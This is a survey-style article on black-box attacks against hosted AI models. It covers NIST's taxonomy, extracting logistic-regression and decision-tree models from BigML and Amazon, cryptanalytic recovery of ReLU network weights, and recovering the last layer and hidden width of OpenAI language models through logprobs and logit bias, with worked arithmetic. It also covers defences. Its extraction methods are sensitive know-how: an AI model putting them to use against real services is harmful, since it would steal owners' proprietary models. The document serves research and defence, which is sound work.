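# Black-box attacks on AI systems using only public access

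## What an attacker with public access can see and do

In a black-box attack on an AI system, the attacker cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its code or its training data. The attacker sends inputs and studies the outputs to infer what they cannot see. Most commercial models can be attacked this way because their owners sell them as a hosted service. The model runs on the owner's computers, and customers reach it through a web page or through an API, an interface that lets their own programs send it inputs. One input and its output together are called a query.

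Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such attacks, produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the paper that reports this count, is a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes to give the field a common vocabulary. It classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture, and analysts assume this much knowledge mainly to test a system against the worst case. A gray-box attacker knows part of the system, such as the architecture but not the weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and works through interfaces that exist for normal use, which is why Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind.

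An attacker with public access can do only what any member of the public or paying customer can do. They can send inputs, read outputs, time the responses, and publish material on the open web, where a company may collect it as training data.

### What comes back from a query

Predictive systems classify or score their inputs, for example by sorting email into spam and not spam or by giving a loan applicant a number. Generative systems produce text, images or other media that resemble their training data. For an attacker, the two differ mostly in how much information each query reveals.

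At minimum, a classifier returns a hard label, which is the name of the class it chose. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, gives the example of a face-recognition service that returns only "match" or "mismatch". Many services also return confidence scores, either for the few most likely classes or for every class. Google's Cloud Vision has tens of thousands of possible labels, so a full set of scores would be of little use to an honest customer. A service can also return an ordered list of labels without scores, as Google Photos did according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018).

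Even a single confidence score helps an attacker a lot. Suppose an attacker slightly alters a photograph of a cat and the label stays "cat". If the service returns only the label, known as a hard label, the attacker learns almost nothing. If it also shows that confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.88, the attacker knows the change helped and can push further in the same direction. Researchers still work on the harder case where the attacker sees only the top label, as in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026).

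Language models are classifiers too, in a sense, since they generate text by choosing one token after another from a fixed vocabulary. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The splitting is fussy: OpenAI warns developers that a leading space or a capital letter can change which tokens a word turns into. At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

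p(i) = e^z(i) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(n))

where z(i) is the logit of token i and n is the size of the vocabulary. The natural logarithm of the probability is the logprob. Real vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the text so far is "She drank a cup of":

| Token | Logit | e^logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
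| tea | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | −0.41 |
| coffee | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | −1.41 |
| soup | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | −2.41 |

The third column adds up to 11.11, so the probability of "tea" is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. A logprob of zero means certainty, and lower logprobs mean less likely tokens. Neighbouring logprobs in the table differ by exactly 1, as the logits do. But an attacker can work out the logits from the logprobs only up to an unknown constant, because logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities.

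Some APIs also let the customer add a number, called a "logit bias", to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100 on models that support this setting, and suggests using it to discourage or encourage particular words. Adding 5 to the logit of "soup" raises its probability from 9% to 94%. An attacker can use the setting to change a hidden logit by a known amount and observe how the output changes.

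An attacker who sees only text can still estimate these probabilities by repeating the question and counting the replies, provided the model samples its tokens according to those probabilities. Estimating the 0.665 to within one percentage point (one standard error) takes about 2,200 queries, whereas a single logprob would give the figure to several decimal places. The number of queries an attack needs therefore depends heavily on how much information each response contains. Vassilev and colleagues therefore grade query access to generative models by how far the customer can steer the generation and whether responses include logprobs or several alternative answers.

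Logprobs have become harder to get from the strongest models. In 2023, OpenAI offered them for each output token and for up to five alternatives at each position (*Using logprobs*). Later documentation from LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models, described twenty alternatives. In November 2026, OpenAI told developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove the logprob settings whenever the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning off, though smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna can. Google's support has varied. Developers in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* complained of hitting a daily cap after three calls to an early Gemini model. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced official support on Google's Vertex AI cloud platform that July. A later customer post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini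 models*, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, though the older 2.5 Flash still did.

An attacker can also see how long each reply takes and how many tokens are billed for it. Reasoning models write out intermediate working before they answer, and OpenAI hides that working but charges for it as output. In an example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of a reply's 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning, which leaves 162 that the customer can read. An attacker can use the token count to measure how much computation an input caused, or the response time to estimate it more roughly.

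OpenAI calculates the charge by multiplying the tokens in each category by a rate per million and adding the results. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, a query the size of the worked example, which has 75 input tokens, costs about 4.8 cents, including 4.1 cents for text the customer never sees. Ten thousand such queries cost about $480. An attacker willing to wait would pay about $290, because background requests with an eight-hour window are 40% off. At the full rate, the same tokens would cost about $120 on the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol.

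### Where public access ends

Public access excludes stolen weights, insider access and break-ins. It also excludes eavesdropping on traffic between a service and its customers, because the eavesdropper is reading other people's queries. Vassilev and colleagues similarly leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity.

An attacker with public access can use only some side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its duration or power use. Any customer can time a response, but measuring a chip's electromagnetic emissions requires being near it, and Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs neighbouring cells of computer memory to infer what they hold, requires running a program on the same machine as the model. Researchers have recovered neural networks with both of these methods, but ordinary customers of a hosted model can't use either.

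In NIST's terms, an attacker with public access has "query access" plus whatever they can achieve by publishing material. Publishing can give them "training data control" if a developer collects the material for training, or "resource control" if a deployed system reads it while answering someone. A further capability, "model control", is the ability to change the model's weights. Companies have sold a limited form of this as fine-tuning, which is extra training on the customer's examples, but OpenAI has now closed fine-tuning to new users, according to its price list.

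Accounts opened under false pretences are a borderline case of public access. The attack works the same way, because the attacker sends the same kind of query through the same interface, but an honest customer might not have been able to open the account, or hundreds of them at once. This distinction matters more as owners put features behind identity checks. For example, OpenAI may ask an organisation to verify itself before it can see summaries of its latest models' reasoning.

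### Three aims

An attacker with public access may want to learn about the model, learn about its data, or degrade the service. NIST's taxonomy instead classifies attacks by the property the attacker violates, and its categories do not exactly match these three goals.

A "privacy compromise" is a leak of restricted or proprietary information about a model or its data. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that security engineers would more often say "confidentiality" than "privacy". One type, the model privacy attack, targets the model itself. The main example is model extraction, in which an attacker uses queries to recover a model's parameters or architecture or to copy its behaviour. Researchers have recovered the last layer of closed language models this way.

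Data privacy attacks try to recover information about a model's training data, and they differ in how much they reveal. Membership inference determines only whether a given record was in the training data, but even that can be harmful if the data came from patients with a rare disease. Property inference reveals a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute. Training data extraction recovers the content itself, as when researchers made ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training text. NIST's privacy category also includes the theft of material that a system holds while it runs, such as the hidden instructions a developer places before the user's input.

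Two of NIST's classes involve degrading the service. In an "integrity violation", the attacker makes the system produce wrong outputs that suit them, either through an adversarial example (an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong) or by poisoning the training data. An "availability breakdown" keeps other users from getting timely, reliable service. Poisoning can cause this, but so can queries alone. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs designed to make the model slow and expensive to run.

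For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add "misuse enablement", in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions to obtain forbidden output. Jailbreaks are in this category. They differ from attacks with the other three aims because the jailbreaker wants the service to work well, but for a purpose the owner has ruled out.

Other authors have found the NIST scheme unwieldy. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, note that model poisoning alone has three NIST identifiers, and they regroup the attacks into eleven types by technique. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort attacks by the direction of influence between data and model, so extraction runs from model to model and membership inference from model to data. Their four classes show how one attack can help with another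 (a copied model, for instance, helps an attacker recover training data), but they include no attacks on a system's speed or running cost. NIST's classes include those attacks and, although they overlap, have the advantage of starting from what the attacker wants.

### What makes an attack practical

An attacker's main constraint is the number of queries. According to *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), attacks pose less of a risk if they cost too much or if a limit on queries would easily stop them. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* notes that response time and the price of each call can also limit queries, even if the owner sets no rule. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods for making classifiers err typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

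An attack's cost is mostly the number of queries times the price per query, plus the attacker's own computing. At 4.8 cents a query, a thousand queries cost $48 and ten million cost $480,000, which is too much for most individuals but not for a competitor.

An attack that uses only public access to its target can still depend on prior knowledge or data that the public does not have. One well-known membership inference method, for example, trains thousands of imitation models, which requires many samples resembling the target's training data. *SoK* treats such auxiliary data as a separate dimension of an attack and measures its quality and quantity.

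Whether an attack was tried on a deployed product also matters, because many published attacks ran only in research settings, against models without the extra checks that surround a commercial service. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that had left the detector uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the optimisation methods common in the literature.

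Thousands of near-identical queries from one account stand out in the owner's logs. But an attacker who develops the attack on a surrogate (a self-built imitation of the target) and then tries the result once on the target leaves almost no trace. Owners can cap queries, flag suspicious ones or return less information with each answer. Vassilev and colleagues caution that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and detection. They also note that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers rely on, so a defence that works against every known attack may still fail against a new one.

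## Copying the classifiers sold by BigML and Amazon

In 2016 a business with data but no machine learning staff could upload a table of records to BigML, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The company trained a model on the records, and the model then answered queries over the internet. BigML and Google also let the owner of a model charge other people for its predictions. Google's minimum was $0.50 per thousand queries. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction and never released the model, so even the customer whose records had trained it had to keep paying to use it.

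Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models on BigML and Amazon using only the prediction interface. They trained the target models in their own accounts on public data, so no business lost anything. In one test, they put a credit-scoring model up for sale from one BigML account and copied it from another. Every copy in the table below gave the same answers as its original on all the inputs they tried.

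| Service | Type of model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 s |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult incomes | 1,485 | 149 s |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 s |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on how Americans like their steak | 4,013 | 2,088 s |

Waiting for replies took up most of the copying time. Each reply took about a tenth of a second on Amazon and half a second on BigML. The two Amazon copies cost 7 and 15 cents. The researchers told the affected companies about the attacks in February 2016.

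### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is a simple classifier for yes-or-no questions. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b the constant. Anyone who receives p can undo the squeezing:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

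The left side is now a known number and the right side is linear in the unknowns, so each confidence score gives one linear equation. A model with d features has d weights and one constant. An attacker therefore needs d + 1 queries, as long as none of them repeats information from the others. Take a model with two features, weights 2 and −1, and constant 0.5:

| Input | Score returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
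|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w(1) + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w(2) + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting b from the second and third equations gives the weights, so the attacker can compute every future prediction for free. The amount of training data doesn't affect the number of queries needed. Across their two-class data sets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113.

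The digits model on Amazon had 64 features and ten classes, so it had 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, and the researchers used one query for each. With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, but ordinary training software can solve them numerically. Each reply includes a probability for every class, so fewer queries can be enough. In a local test on a five-class model with 530 unknowns, 265 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. A small neural network with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries to reach the same level of agreement.

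The income model was harder because Amazon sorted numerical features into bins before using them. The attackers first had to find the bin edges by searching for the values at which the score jumped. Amazon made the rest easier by accepting queries with missing features and treating those features as zero, which let the attackers isolate one weight at a time.

Copying a model can also reduce the number of queries other attacks need. An existing attack could reconstruct recognisable faces from a face-recognition model trained on 40 people, but it needed about 20,600 queries per face, or about 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy on their own machine.

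### Mapping a decision tree

Equation solving fails on decision trees, which BigML sold, because their confidence scores don't vary smoothly with the input. A tree applies a series of tests to the input and ends at a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score. But the score is often unique to that leaf, so the attacker can use it to recognise the leaf.

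Suppose a lender's tree gives an applicant with an income of 50 (thousand) the answer "refuse, 0.83". The attacker changes only the income. At 0 the answer is "refuse, 0.97" and at 100 it is "approve, 0.71", so the tree must split on income somewhere on each side of 50. The attacker finds the thresholds, say 40 and 60, by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes about 17 queries to locate each one to the nearest thousandth. The attacker does the same for every other feature, notes each new leaf, and repeats the search from there until no unexplored leaves remain.

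The method misses splits when leaves share a label and a score. The steak tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct answers, and the first version of the attack produced a copy that agreed with it on only 92% of test inputs. Attackers could avoid this problem because BigML accepted incomplete queries. If a query left out a feature, the tree stopped at the question about it, and the reply named the feature. Attackers could start with an empty query, learn the first question, and work down the tree one layer at a time. This approach recovered the steak tree completely and reduced the number of queries needed for the credit tree from 1,722 to 1,150.

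### When the service returns only a label

Even if a service stops returning scores, an attacker can still find a linear model's boundary, w·x + b = 0, using labels that show only which side of it an input lies on. Lowd and Meek had already shown how in 2005. The attacker takes one input from each side and repeatedly halves the gap between them until a point lands almost on the boundary, then finds more such points in other directions. Enough of these points determine the boundary, but not the scores. For example, weights of 4 and −2 with a constant of 1 would give exactly the same labels as the model in the worked example, but different scores.

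Tramèr and colleagues found that this took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. They needed only about 827 queries for over 99% agreement when they trained a rough copy, queried the service on the inputs the copy was least certain about, and retrained it. Models with more than two classes took 26,000 queries on average, and the digits model took 65,000. Hiding the scores therefore multiplied the cost of the attack but left it affordable, since even 65,000 queries would have cost only $6.50 at Amazon's price. Neural networks were harder to copy. After 108,200 queries per model, the copies agreed with the originals on about 99% of test inputs, and the researchers doubted that an attacker would save any money at higher budgets.

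Rounding the scores protects a model less than hiding them. BigML already rounded to five decimal places, which had no effect on the equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one that used only labels. In the worked example, rounding to two places would give the attacker weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 instead of 2 and −1.

### Accuracy and fidelity

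*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copy's accuracy, which is how well it does the task, from its fidelity, which is how closely it agrees with the original. If the original misreads a badly written 7 as a 1, a copy with high accuracy answers 7, while one with high fidelity answers 1. The paper ties this distinction to the attacker's motive. A thief who wants a free product needs accuracy, as does a company that trains a rival language model on another model's answers. Someone preparing a further attack, such as a search for inputs that fool the original, needs fidelity. Perfect fidelity is called functional equivalence, which means that the two models agree on every possible input.

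Accuracy is the easier goal. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier with 193 million parameters that had been trained on a billion Instagram images. They had it label about 130,000 public photographs and trained their own network on the answers. Their best copy chose the right class out of 1,000 for 64.5% of test images, against 62.5% for a network trained the same way on the photographs' original labels. The queries therefore improved accuracy slightly, but the copy was still far less accurate than the target, which scored 84.2%. On CIFAR-10, a much easier set of small pictures in ten classes, a copy made with 4,000 queries scored 93.3%, compared with the target's 95.8%.

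Training alone falls well short of perfect fidelity. It involves chance, from the random starting weights to the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data produce different models. In tests on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, models trained on exactly the same labelled data agreed on about 93.4% of test images and only 60% of random inputs. Fixing every random seed raised agreement on the test images to just 93.7%, because graphics chips do not compute in precisely the same way each time.

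An attacker who wants functional equivalence therefore has to calculate the weights directly, but even that cannot work for every network. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks give a non-zero output only in a tiny region of the input space, which an attacker can find only by luck. Four ordinary 8-bit pixels are enough to hide such a region among 256^4, or 4.3 billion, combinations. Their proof covers the worst case, though, and trained networks are usually easier to copy.

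### Reading weights from the kinks

Most work on exact recovery targets networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units is piecewise linear, so if an attacker moves the input along a straight line, the output follows straight segments joined at kinks. Each kink occurs where a unit switches on or off.

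The size of a kink depends on the unit's weights. Take a unit with the weights from the earlier example, whose output the network multiplies by 3:

f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x(1) − x(2) + 0.5)

The unit switches at (−0.25, 0), where the sum inside the brackets is zero. An attacker who finds that point by searching along a line can measure the slope of the output on either side of it. The slope changes by 6 in the x(1) direction and by 3 in the x(2) direction, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. When x(1) and x(2) increase together at the same rate, the slope changes by only 3. It would change by 9 if the weights had the same sign, so they have opposite signs.

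The weights must then be proportional to (2, −1) or to (−2, 1). Their overall size does not matter because doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The constant follows from the position of the kink. Only the sign of each unit's weights is still unknown, and it determines on which side of the kink the unit is active. With a single unit, the sign is easy to find because the output is flat on the inactive side. In a large network, hundreds of other units keep the output sloping on both sides, so flatness does not reveal the sign.

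Jagielski and colleagues used this method on networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). With about 1.2 million queries, they copied a network of 100,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, and the copy's answers differed from the original's on 2 of 10,000 test images. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) made the method far more precise and extended it to networks with more hidden layers. They treated the network like a cipher whose key is its weights. Their attack resembled a standard test of ciphers, in which the analyst chooses the inputs and studies how small changes to them affect the output. After recovering the first layer, they could calculate its output, "peel off" that layer and attack the next.

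Their copy of a 100,000-parameter network took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and its output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000004. At Amazon's 2016 price, the queries would have cost about $300. The deepest network they recovered had three hidden layers and only 1,110 parameters. Deeper networks are harder to copy partly because errors grow from layer to layer. An error of one part in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which was enough to ruin the third until the team found a way to refine its estimates. In the general case, their method also has to find the signs by trying every combination, which would take up to 2^256 attempts for a layer of 256 units.

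### How large and how deep

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed the need for that search. Starting from a kink, they nudged the input in two opposite directions chosen to change the target unit's sum a lot and the other units' sums very little. The change reaches the output only when the unit is on. Comparing the two outputs once can mislead, so they repeated the test at 200 points for each unit. The time required grows polynomially with the number of units, rather than exponentially as in the old search. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters, they found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

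The experiment recovered only the signs of the 1.2-million-parameter network's weights and took their sizes as already known. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) tested the recovery of both signs and sizes in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) recount in *Navigating the Deep* that these tests showed the sizes to be the bottleneck. Nobody could reliably recover them beyond the third layer. Liu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. In deep layers the attacker's equations often lacked enough independent information to determine the weights, and kinks from later layers could be mistaken for kinks in the layer under attack.

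With both problems fixed, Liu and colleagues carried out a complete attack on networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's relative error was at most 0.00036 across 73% of the input space. The achievement is in the networks' depth rather than their size. The larger eight-unit network, trained on CIFAR-10, works out to about 25,000 parameters, but only about 500 of them are outside the first layer, which is the easiest to attack.

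These attacks all require the service to return its raw score at full precision. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, published the first attack that could in theory recover an equivalent ReLU network from labels alone. It took several hours on one processor core for a network of 100,000 parameters, but its running time grew exponentially because it had to work out the signs. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, found a faster method based on the boundary between two labels. In a ReLU network this boundary consists of flat pieces, and it bends where a unit switches. The attacker can't see slopes but can work out the angle of each piece by testing which inputs change the label, and the angles on either side of a bend carry information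 about the unit's weights.

Two later papers by one group qualified that result and then completed it. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) pointed out that some units are almost always on. The attacker has to find an input that makes such a unit switch, which becomes exponentially harder with depth, and a single unrecovered unit can halt the attack. They proposed recovering the missing weights from the next layer instead. The 2024 attack also needed so many precise measurements to find the signs that its inventors had tested this step on trained networks by looking inside them.

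Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, recovered the signs from bends the attacker had already collected, without further queries. This allowed the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but this does not directly measure agreement on the digits and clothing the networks were trained to recognise.

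The largest networks recovered completely have around 100,000 parameters and very few layers, and the deepest have eight layers of a few units each. The Instagram-trained classifier is nearly 2,000 times larger than the largest of these. Researchers have recovered only the last layer of much bigger commercial language models. The attacks on ReLU networks also generally assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input, and that the model computes with high precision. The second assumption fails for a service that accepts ordinary photographs, because an attacker cannot change an 8-bit pixel by a millionth. Researchers are also trying to overcome some of these limits. For example, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks, long the standard type for images, without assuming a known architecture.

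### What explanations give away

Some services return an explanation with each prediction, so that a rejected applicant can see the reason or an auditor can check for bias. These explanations can undo much of the protection gained by hiding scores. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on model extraction.

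The most revealing kind is a gradient, which shows how much a small change in each feature would change the output. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one query gives the attacker everything but the constant. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer of h units and d inputs, the number of gradient queries needed grows roughly as h log h, while the number of label queries must grow at least as fast as d × h. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues describe, a copy of a digit-reading network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. Gradients also reduce the number of queries needed to copy larger networks, but the number remains high. Another team needed 2.5 million queries with gradients, and 20 million without, to bring a CIFAR-10 copy to 81% accuracy.

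A counterfactual explanation shows the customer what would have changed the decision, for example "approved if your income were 41". This gives an attacker a point just across the decision boundary, which they would otherwise have to search for. With about 1,000 queries, one team used counterfactuals to copy an income classifier with 93% fidelity. Another team recovered decision trees exactly, often with orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding, provided the service always returned the nearest counterfactual of its kind.

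Some explanations don't help an attacker, and in one of the studies, scores for the importance of individual pixels gave too little information to copy image models. Oksuz and colleagues also warn that many papers change the attack and the explanation at the same time, which makes it hard to say how much the explanation contributed. Turning explanations off is only a partial defence, because an attacker can build a local copy of the model and derive explanations from that.

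### What owners can do

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, sort defences into detecting an attack, preventing it, proving ownership of a stolen model, and combinations of these. A detector such as PRADA examines a customer's successive queries for patterns that honest use would not produce. It is more likely to catch an attacker whose queries close in on a decision boundary than one who submits ordinary photographs for labelling, and Jagielski and colleagues note that attacks with queries fixed in advance bypass such monitoring. The equation-solving attack uses random inputs that can be sent in a single batch. Zhao and colleagues also expect limits on the number of queries to become less effective as attackers learn to extract more from each one.

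Owners can try to prevent copying by adding noise to a model's outputs, rounding them or withholding scores. These measures also give honest customers a worse product, a trade-off that Zhao and colleagues identify as a central difficulty. Owners can partly avoid it by building a watermark into the model, a recognisable pattern of behaviour that should survive in a copy. The watermark can support a claim of ownership against the thief, but only after the model has been copied.

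Jagielski and colleagues said in 2019 that any of the usual limits on output would break their exact-recovery attack, but label-only attacks have since made such limits a less reliable defence. Kurian and Aysu proposed a different approach, Train to Defend, which they presented as the first defence designed against cryptanalytic extraction. In November 2026, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* presented a way to break it.

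## Recovering the last layer and the size of closed language models

The attacks that recover small ReLU networks exactly work inwards from the input, one layer at a time. They fail on commercial language models, which are far larger, contain components those attacks can't handle, and accept only whole tokens as input. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) starts from the output instead. Its attack recovered the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. It also found the width of three others, including two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. No earlier attack had extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

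### Why the outputs reveal the width

A language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of this list, d, is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer then multiplies the hidden vector v by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the result is the list of logits:

z = W · v

A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its hidden dimension. The 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 8,192, so its 32,000 logits depend on only 8,192 numbers. The logits therefore can't all vary independently, and an attacker who collects enough of them can work out the hidden dimension.

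A toy model with four tokens and two hidden dimensions shows how. The attacker sees the logits in the last three columns but neither W nor v:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, v = (2, 1) | Prompt 2, v = (1, 3) | Prompt 3, v = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| coffee | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| soup | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| sand | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The attacker learns nothing new from the third prompt, because its logits are twice those of the first prompt minus those of the second. The logits of any further prompt will also be a linear combination of the first two columns. Only two columns are independent, so the model has two hidden dimensions.

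Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of others. The attacker instead uses singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a table of numbers into independent patterns and measures the strength of each, called its singular value. The toy table's singular values are 6.7, 5.5 and 0. With rounding errors, the last would be tiny instead of zero, and the attacker would count the two values before the sharp drop.

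The attacker must send more prompts than the model's hidden dimension, d, because n prompts can reveal at most n patterns. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. With 1,024 or 1,536 prompts, every singular value was large. Past 2,048 prompts, the number of large values stopped growing. In tests on six open models, the method came within one of the listed dimension for five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the listed 768, but the researchers found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

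The decomposition also yields a version of W itself, though with an ambiguity that the attacker can't remove. Suppose someone doubled the first column of W in the toy model and halved the first number in every hidden vector. All the logits would stay the same. More generally, any invertible d × d matrix G can mix the columns of W as long as the reverse mixing happens to v:

W · v = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · v)

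The attacker therefore recovers W · G for some unknown G. For the LLaMA model, this leaves about 67 million (8,192²) of the last layer's 262 million numbers undetermined. Carlini and colleagues proved that no attacker can recover W exactly from the logits of an ordinary transformer. In principle, an attacker could reduce the ambiguity by about half, to a rotation, but the researchers had no efficient way to do so.

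### Getting the logits from the API

No commercial service returned complete logits. OpenAI's API returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens and let customers apply a logit bias to as many as 300 tokens per query. An attacker could combine these two features to recover the complete logits.

The attacker starts with the likeliest token, R, and picks another token, i, whose logit they want to know. They add a bias B large enough to lift i into the top five, and read both logprobs, y_R and y_i. To turn logits into logprobs, the model subtracts the same quantity S from each of them (S is the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula):

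y_R = z_R − S

y_i = z_i + B − S

Subtracting the second line from the first removes S:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

In the toy model, the most likely token for prompt 1 is "soup", with a logit of 3. If the attacker adds 10 to the logit of "sand", the API returns a logprob of −0.0005 for "sand" and −8.0005 for "soup". The formula gives −8.0005 + 0.0005 + 10 = 2, which is the true difference between the original logits of "soup" (3) and "sand" (1). The attacker still learns only the differences between logits, but these are enough to count the dimensions.

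Each query can lift four tokens into the top five alongside R, so getting all the logits for one prompt takes 25,000 queries if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Finding only the hidden dimension, d, takes far fewer queries per prompt, because logits for slightly more than d tokens are enough. For a model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the total is about 2,048 × 2,048 / 4, or a million queries. The researchers reduced this number further by using the biases to make the model repeat one token many times. Each repetition lengthened the text, which gave them the logits for a new prompt within the same query.

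The attack also works on more restricted APIs. If a service returns only the top token's logprob and allows a bias of only 0 or −1, the attacker can lower one token at a time and measure how much more likely the top token becomes. Even without logprobs, the attacker can raise a token's bias until it becomes the output, and the bias needed shows how far its logit was below the top token's. The best version of this logprob-free approach took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the API returned five logprobs, and was somewhat less precise.

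### What the attack recovered

OpenAI gave permission for the experiments and confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the full last layer | Error in recovered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
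| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

Each error is the typical difference between the recovered and true weights, after the researchers chose the G that made the two matrices match best. For comparison, a random matrix had an error of about 0.02 on open models. At OpenAI's request, the researchers withheld the dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models. They also did not recover the last layers of the three newer models, to protect the weights, and they later deleted the data they had collected.

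Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish a figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their work was harder in one respect because the version they queried gave slightly different probabilities for the same query. They suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query and used the difference between those tokens' logprobs to tell which copy had replied.

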